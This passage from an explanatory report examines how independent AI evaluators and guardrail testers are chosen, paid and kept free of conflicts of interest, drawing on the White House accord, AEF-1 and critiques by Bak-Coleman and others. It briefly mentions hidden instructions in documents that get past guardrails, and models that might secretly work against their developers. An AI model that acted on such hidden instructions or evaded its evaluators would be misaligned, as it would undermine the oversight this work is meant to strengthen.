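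Larger gaps can have innocent causes. Anthropic reported 65% on the same benchmark for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% and attributed the gap to different test settings. In the data that Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected, 94 of the 181 groups of results from several organizations contained scores that differed by more than their 5% threshold. The researchers don't say whether the developers' scores were usually higher.

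Developers can also raise a score by choosing the most favorable of several reasonable settings, perhaps without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested many plausible instructions on embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Most models' published scores were above the median result. A developer could produce this pattern just by reporting the instruction that worked best during development.

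Developers also decide what to leave out. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded how much detail reports gave on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 out of 3, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because the researchers searched for outside papers on each subject but gave a developer's report a zero for every subject it skipped. The scores also don't measure accuracy. Still, one developer told the researchers that such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

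None of these studies compares guardrail makers' scores with outsiders' scores. The gap could well be larger for guardrails than for GPQA Diamond, because guardrail makers often choose their own test questions, while everyone who runs GPQA Diamond uses the same questions with known answers.

### What carries over to guardrails

The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked because smoke contains a definite amount of soot and everyone measured it the same way. Rerunning a seller's attacks on the same version of a guardrail would likewise expose a tester who had invented the results, though nobody has shown that inventing results is common among guardrail laboratories. Rerunning the attacks wouldn't show whether the choice of attacks had favored the guardrail.

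In the bank's example, reversing the seller's mix to 200 typed attacks and 800 hidden ones would lower the score from 93% to 78% (0.2 × 98% for typed attacks + 0.8 × 73% for hidden ones), without dishonesty in either test.

Testers can use the same attacks and still disagree about what they have measured. When an assistant refuses a harmful request, the guardrail may have blocked it, or the model behind the guardrail may have refused it. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), how much credit the guardrail gets depends on what the test procedure passes to it.

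So repeat tests are useful only if someone other than the seller chooses the attacks. A regulator or industry body could keep a large private pool with fixed proportions of typed and hidden attacks. The first tester would draw 1,000 attacks from it, and a second would draw another 200. If the first reported 93% but the true rate was 85%, the second would probably get between 80% and 90%, and that gap would be a good reason to investigate.

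Surprise checks should work well for AI defenses too. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and could run their filters harder that day. Similarly, the company that sold the bank its guardrail tested it at the strictest setting, and the bank later chose a looser one. An unannounced test of the assistant that customers actually use would reveal the difference.

Paying for accuracy is harder to copy in AI testing. If the first tester discovered a new kind of attack that the second didn't know about, the first tester's lower score for the defense would look like an error and reduce its pay. A better bonus might reward each serious weakness that the second tester can reproduce.

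Random assignment requires enough competent testers to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and they wanted more assigned work than was available. Fewer experts can test guardrails, and some of them work for companies that sell guardrails. Random assignment also requires someone with the power to assign testers. Proposals for central assignment exist, but AI companies still control the terms on which outsiders evaluate their models, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

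Better audits in Gujarat reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to cut off a plant's electricity. The EU AI Act sets no minimum detection rate, so a seller that had to report 73% instead of 93% could keep selling the same guardrail. The seller would have a reason to improve it only if buyers noticed and cared about the lower figure.

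## Independence terms for AI evaluators written in 2026

In autumn 2026, the largest AI developers promised to let outsiders check their safety work, which started an argument about who counts as an outsider. The promises cover frontier models, the most capable ones, and not the guardrails that a bank might buy. But the bank's AI assistant may run on a frontier model, and an evaluator can have the same ties to the model's developer that a laboratory has to a guardrail's seller.

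### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord takes up two pages, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Most of its wording appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company must have:

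- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behavior, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside assessor has to establish whether the controls "are operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether they are good enough. If a developer intends a filter to stop 80% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and the assessor finds that it does, the assessor can give it a clean report even though one request in five gets through.

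The board committee resembles the audit committee that hires a US public company's auditor, but it only has to oversee the assessors and receive their reports. The managers who built the controls could therefore still choose who assesses those controls. None of the four layers requires the company to publish anything.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

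Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without specifying what independence means, who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In her Fortune essay, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she gives an example that the four layers would not rule out, in which a firm helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow assessment of them and then issues a favorable report.

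Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance, as the essay states, so it would gain from a rule that only accredited assessors qualify. She also praises the joint certification from the AICPA and AIUC as "a promising step", and Schellman was AIUC's first outside auditor. Her criticism doesn't depend on these interests, because anyone can read one page of text and see that the definition is missing. Her remedies deserve a little more caution. She asks for minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews, which would all help, but the developer could still choose and pay its assessor.

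### AEF-1 and the letter that followed it

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organizations that test AI systems, had already published a more detailed set of terms, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and a Princeton University project among the other founding members, and reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

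AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Its main provisions on conflicts of interest deal with four kinds of tie:

- Control: the developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Employment: the evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.
- Equity: the evaluator must disclose certain shareholdings, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.
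- Anything else: the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.

An evaluator can fail the rule on control, but the other rules mainly give readers information for judging how much a tie matters.

In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026). An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access like an employee's. More than 100 people signed the letter in a personal capacity, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and AIUC's cofounder Rajiv Dattani. Under the letter's terms, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and the evaluator's pay must not depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps editorial control and may publish its findings and evidence, but the company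 gets a limited time to remove material that would damage security, privacy, public safety or the company's intellectual property.

The letter came out 11 days before the accord, so the White House and the companies could have adopted its definition of independence.

The people who wrote these terms will be judged by them, like the antivirus makers that helped write AMTSO's standard. All three of the letter's examples of AEF-1's "early adoption" come from founding members of the Forum. A ban on other business with developers also costs a nonprofit research group less than it costs a security company. None of this makes the ban a bad rule, but security companies had less say in it than in AMTSO's standard.

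Outsiders also have trouble checking whether an evaluation meets the terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to analyze 12 evaluation projects from public documents. The contracts were secret, so the researchers had to judge independence from observable signs. They also found that AEF-1 fits some projects imperfectly because it was designed with third-party evaluations of developers' systems in mind. A bank applying AEF-1 to a guardrail laboratory would face both problems.

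### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticized the Forum in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 28 November, which traces money and staff moving between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and, on 3 December, published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which lists loopholes in AEF-1.

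The table lists the ties that worry him alongside the provisions he discusses. "General duty" means that the requirement to disclose potential conflicts covers the tie, but there is no specific question about it.

| Tie | What AEF-1 provides |
| --- | --- |
| An evaluator also works for the developer | A specific question |
| An evaluator left the developer last month, or recently consulted for it | General duty |
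| An evaluator is discussing a job with the developer | General duty |
| A rival of the developer owns part of the evaluator | Disclosure of the stake |
| A rival controls the evaluator | Disclosure of any stake, but no ban |
| An evaluator's sister or father holds shares in the developer | General duty |
| The evaluator's donor holds shares in the developer | General duty |

AEF-1's question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the evaluated company at the same time, and Bak-Coleman's criticism that it misses recent jobs is well founded. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and US audit firms generally have to wait a year before auditing a client that has hired one of their auditors as finance chief. Bak-Coleman found a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was credited on a METR report evaluating OpenAI,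 but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the old job. He also found that a coauthor of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card.

These cases don't show that anyone softened a finding. A former employee may be loyal, resentful or neither, and will often know better than an outsider where to look for problems. But readers need to know about a tie to take it into account, and an evaluator could easily add a line about past employers.

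Job offers create a sharper conflict because the evaluator still has something to gain. One member of METR's team for a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist's answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was correct. Bak-Coleman's link for this case leads to the assessment's section on disclosures, so METR apparently reported the talks itself. The general duty to disclose therefore brought out a conflict that the specific question did not cover, but a buyer's compliance analyst who copied only the "No" into a risk file would have missed it.

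Disclosure was also the mildest remedy METR had. It could have taken that person off the assessment instead, but it might then have lost someone hard to replace.

AEF-1 mentions direct shareholdings of spouses, partners and dependents. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister and whose father has invested in the company under evaluation, and argues that no specific question would reveal either tie. He is probably right, but disclosure requirements need a limit because few people know what their siblings own. A question about close relatives' large holdings "as far as you know" would be about as much as anyone could answer honestly.

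Friendships are even harder to cover in independence terms. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally have a conflict if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Readers cannot tell from the disclosure whether these ties involve the people who wrote a particular report.

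Bak-Coleman's most far-reaching objection is about donors. Many of the Forum's members rely on charities whose wealthy founders have also invested in AI companies. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspect oil companies. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but argues that the public has to trust the structure rather than the individuals.

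The comparison is effective but leaves out the size and direction of the interest. A donor with 1% of their wealth in one developer has much less at stake than a donor with half. Many of these charities also have links to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members consider advanced AI extremely dangerous. Donors who hold that view might welcome alarming results, donors who own AI shares might prefer reassuring ones, and some donors fit both descriptions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to the movement. Evaluators could address both concerns by publishing their main donors and those donors' large holdings in AI companies, if the donors agreed.

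METR's policy includes a reasonable test for all these ties. Staff should write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This test is close to the accountants' standard of "independence in appearance". Its weakness is that METR's staff have to guess how the outsider would react.

### Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic

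In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, as one of its embedded safety assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was among the investors when Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025.

Bak-Coleman uses the case to show that AEF-1's rule on control covers only the developer under evaluation. Even if Anthropic owned all of Goodfire, the rule would let Goodfire assess OpenAI. Anthropic's actual stake may be small, and Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't say whether it brings any control. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire must disclose it to comply with AEF-1.

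The Forum's later letter partly closes this gap by barring ownership by "frontier AI companies", not just the company under evaluation. But it doesn't specify how large a stake counts as ownership. Anthropic became a part owner of Goodfire when it invested, which could make Goodfire ineligible under a strict reading, but not if "owned" means majority-owned.

Anthropic's stake gives it an interest in harsh findings about OpenAI. Goodfire presumably wants OpenAI to keep working with it, which is a reason for leniency that has nothing to do with Anthropic's shares. Leniency is more likely to remain in a published report because OpenAI, like a vendor that can dispute its SecureIQLab score, has no reason to challenge an error in its favor.

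Anthropic's investment also raises a confidentiality problem for OpenAI. An embedded assessor may see unreleased models and internal research, and Anthropic, a competitor, is one of the assessor's shareholders. OpenAI can protect itself by contract, and since the investment was public, it presumably understood the risk.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a guideline panelist's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one in the guideline. The panelist may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations concerned. Under a similar rule for AI evaluators, Goodfire could examine OpenAI's models and report what it found, but an assessor with no OpenAI competitor among its shareholders would decide how serious the findings were.

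### An evaluator that sells defenses

Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year. A developer pays it $1 million to evaluate a chatbot and another $3 million for the guardrail that protects the same chatbot. The evaluator's staff don't work for the developer, and neither company owns shares in the other.

AEF-1's questions about employment and equity would not reveal a conflict if an evaluator earned 40% of its income from selling guardrails to the developer it evaluates. The evaluator might fail the test on control, since a customer that large has considerable power over it. But a large customer doesn't appoint managers or approve budgets, so the evaluator could plausibly deny that it was under anyone's control. It would still have a general duty to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The guardrail contract is plainly such a conflict, so an honest evaluator would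 have to disclose it and could then carry on. AEF-1 would probably treat this arrangement like that of a payment-card assessor that sells firewalls to the shops it assesses.

The Forum's letter is stricter. The $3 million guardrail contract is surely "other significant commercial business", so the evaluator would have to give up either that contract or the evaluation. But the word "other" exempts the evaluation fee, much as the FIPS 140 rules exempt testing fees. An evaluator could therefore still get most of its income from one developer, a situation the accountants' 15% limit would cover.

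A test based on the amount of money misses self-review. If the guardrail contract were worth only $50,000, or the evaluator supplied the guardrail free to attract customers, the business would no longer be significant, but the evaluator would still be evaluating its own product. If an attack got past the guardrail, a frank report would embarrass the evaluator as well as the developer. The terms would therefore need a separate rule that nobody may evaluate a system containing a defense they made or chose. Desai's example of the firm that designed the controls under review illustrates the same gap.

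Gray Swan sells guardrails and also tests models for their developers. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs that they might secretly work against their developers, promotes a product called Watcher on its website. If a developer bought Watcher while Apollo was evaluating that developer's models, Apollo would have to decide whether the sale was significant, and readers would have to trust its decision unless it published the amount.

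### Who chooses the assessor, and who pays

AEF-1 and the letter restrict which evaluators a developer may use but leave the choice to the developer. Other proposals would change the choice, the payment or both:

| Proposal | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | The developer | Not specified |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | The developer, which should embed several | Not specified, but funding must survive unflattering findings |
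| Licensed verification bodies, as the Institute for Law and AI describes them | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer |
| Pooled assessment fund | Whoever runs the fund | Developers jointly |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse |

Developers generally prefer to decide for themselves when to have an outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member firms carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate". It expects these assessments to confirm a developer's own results, add an independent method or supply expertise that the developer lacks. These are good uses of an outside assessor, but a developer that decides when an assessment is appropriate can also rule one out when the timing is awkward.

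Licensing would at least remove incompetent assessors. Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification bodies, which could show how many capable firms come forward before anyone has to rely on them. But developers could still look for a lenient assessor, just as manufacturers can look for a lenient accredited laboratory.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum, because donations have been too small and unpredictable. A developer then couldn't punish a critical evaluator just by not renewing its contract. If five developers each contributed $4 million, one that resented an evaluation could withhold a fifth of the money, but the evaluator's fee would not depend on that developer alone.

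All five developers could still dislike an evaluator that often recommends delaying a release, and a fund run by their industry body might gradually stop hiring it. So the fund needs managers whom the developers can't replace.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal goes further than the others. Its clearinghouse would accredit evaluators, fund them and assign them to companies. This is the closest of the proposals to the Gujarat trial, which also included surprise repeat measurements. To get similar results, the clearinghouse would also need funding for repeat evaluations.

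A clearinghouse would also concentrate power. If it favored one style of testing, every developer would get that style, and any weakness the style missed would go unnoticed everywhere. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. A clearinghouse could do the same by assigning two evaluators at a time.

Who chooses the evaluator matters less if the developer still decides what is evaluated. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' own safety claims and publish the outcome. This produces clear results, but a developer could claim only that its model resists instructions typed by a user, and an evaluator could truthfully confirm that while hidden instructions in documents still worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers this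 better because it would have auditors verify developers' claims and also assess their systems and practices against outside standards. It proposes four audit levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If the level were stated, a bank would know how thorough the audit was, which it can't tell from the word "audited" alone.

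### Scarce experts and access by permission

The practical objection to any strict terms is that few people can do this work, and many of them learned it at the companies they would evaluate. This objection is serious for some rules but not others. Suppose 200 people are qualified, and 100 of them have worked for one of five developers in the past four years, 20 for each. A rule that bars people from evaluating a developer they recently worked for would leave 180 evaluators for each developer. A rule that bars anyone who recently worked for any of the five would leave only 100. The narrower rule deals with most of what Bak-Coleman found among former employees, while excluding a tenth of the qualified people from each developer's evaluations instead of half.

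The real numbers are unknown, and the shortage is worse in specialized fields. If only six people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and three of them used to work for the same developer, even the narrow rule could exclude half of the qualified people. The cardiologists' compromise could help here too, by letting those three run tests without deciding the report's conclusions.

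Access is a harder problem because the developers control it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic had granted METR that access by October. An evaluator that can read internal records and question staff will catch problems that an outside tester would miss, and will raise fewer false alarms.

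SE Gyges answers that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The comparison with banks does fail on the second point, because a developer can decline to invite back an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors for that reason. Bak-Coleman lists future access among the pressures that AEF-1 can't address. No disclosure rule would help here, because every embedded evaluator has the same conflict.

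Developers could also end up with lenient evaluators without pressuring anyone. Suppose three evaluators with different methods would report 30, 20 and 10 problems a year at the same developer. The developer finds the first evaluator's approach unproductive and replaces it with another that would report 20. The average number of reported problems falls from 20 to about 17, although the models are no safer and every evaluator has been honest.

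The Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliation, including retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues after unflattering findings. Those are the right protections, but under a voluntary arrangement evaluators get them only if developers agree. Long fixed terms would be a simple improvement. If a developer can end a three-year contract only for a breach of security or confidentiality, the evaluator has little to fear in the first two years. However, a long contract also gives the evaluator more time to become friendly with the developer's staff. Accountants deal with that problem by rotating the partner in charge. Rotation is missing from the letter's list of protections, which is explicitly incomplete.

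Only a law could give evaluators access without the developer's permission. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models need to be.

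A law requiring every developer to hire an evaluator would increase demand for evaluators, but it would not make them more independent if developers could still end the contracts at will. For now, a bank reading an embedded evaluator's report can ask how long the evaluator's access lasts, who can end it, and whether any earlier evaluator left before its term ended.
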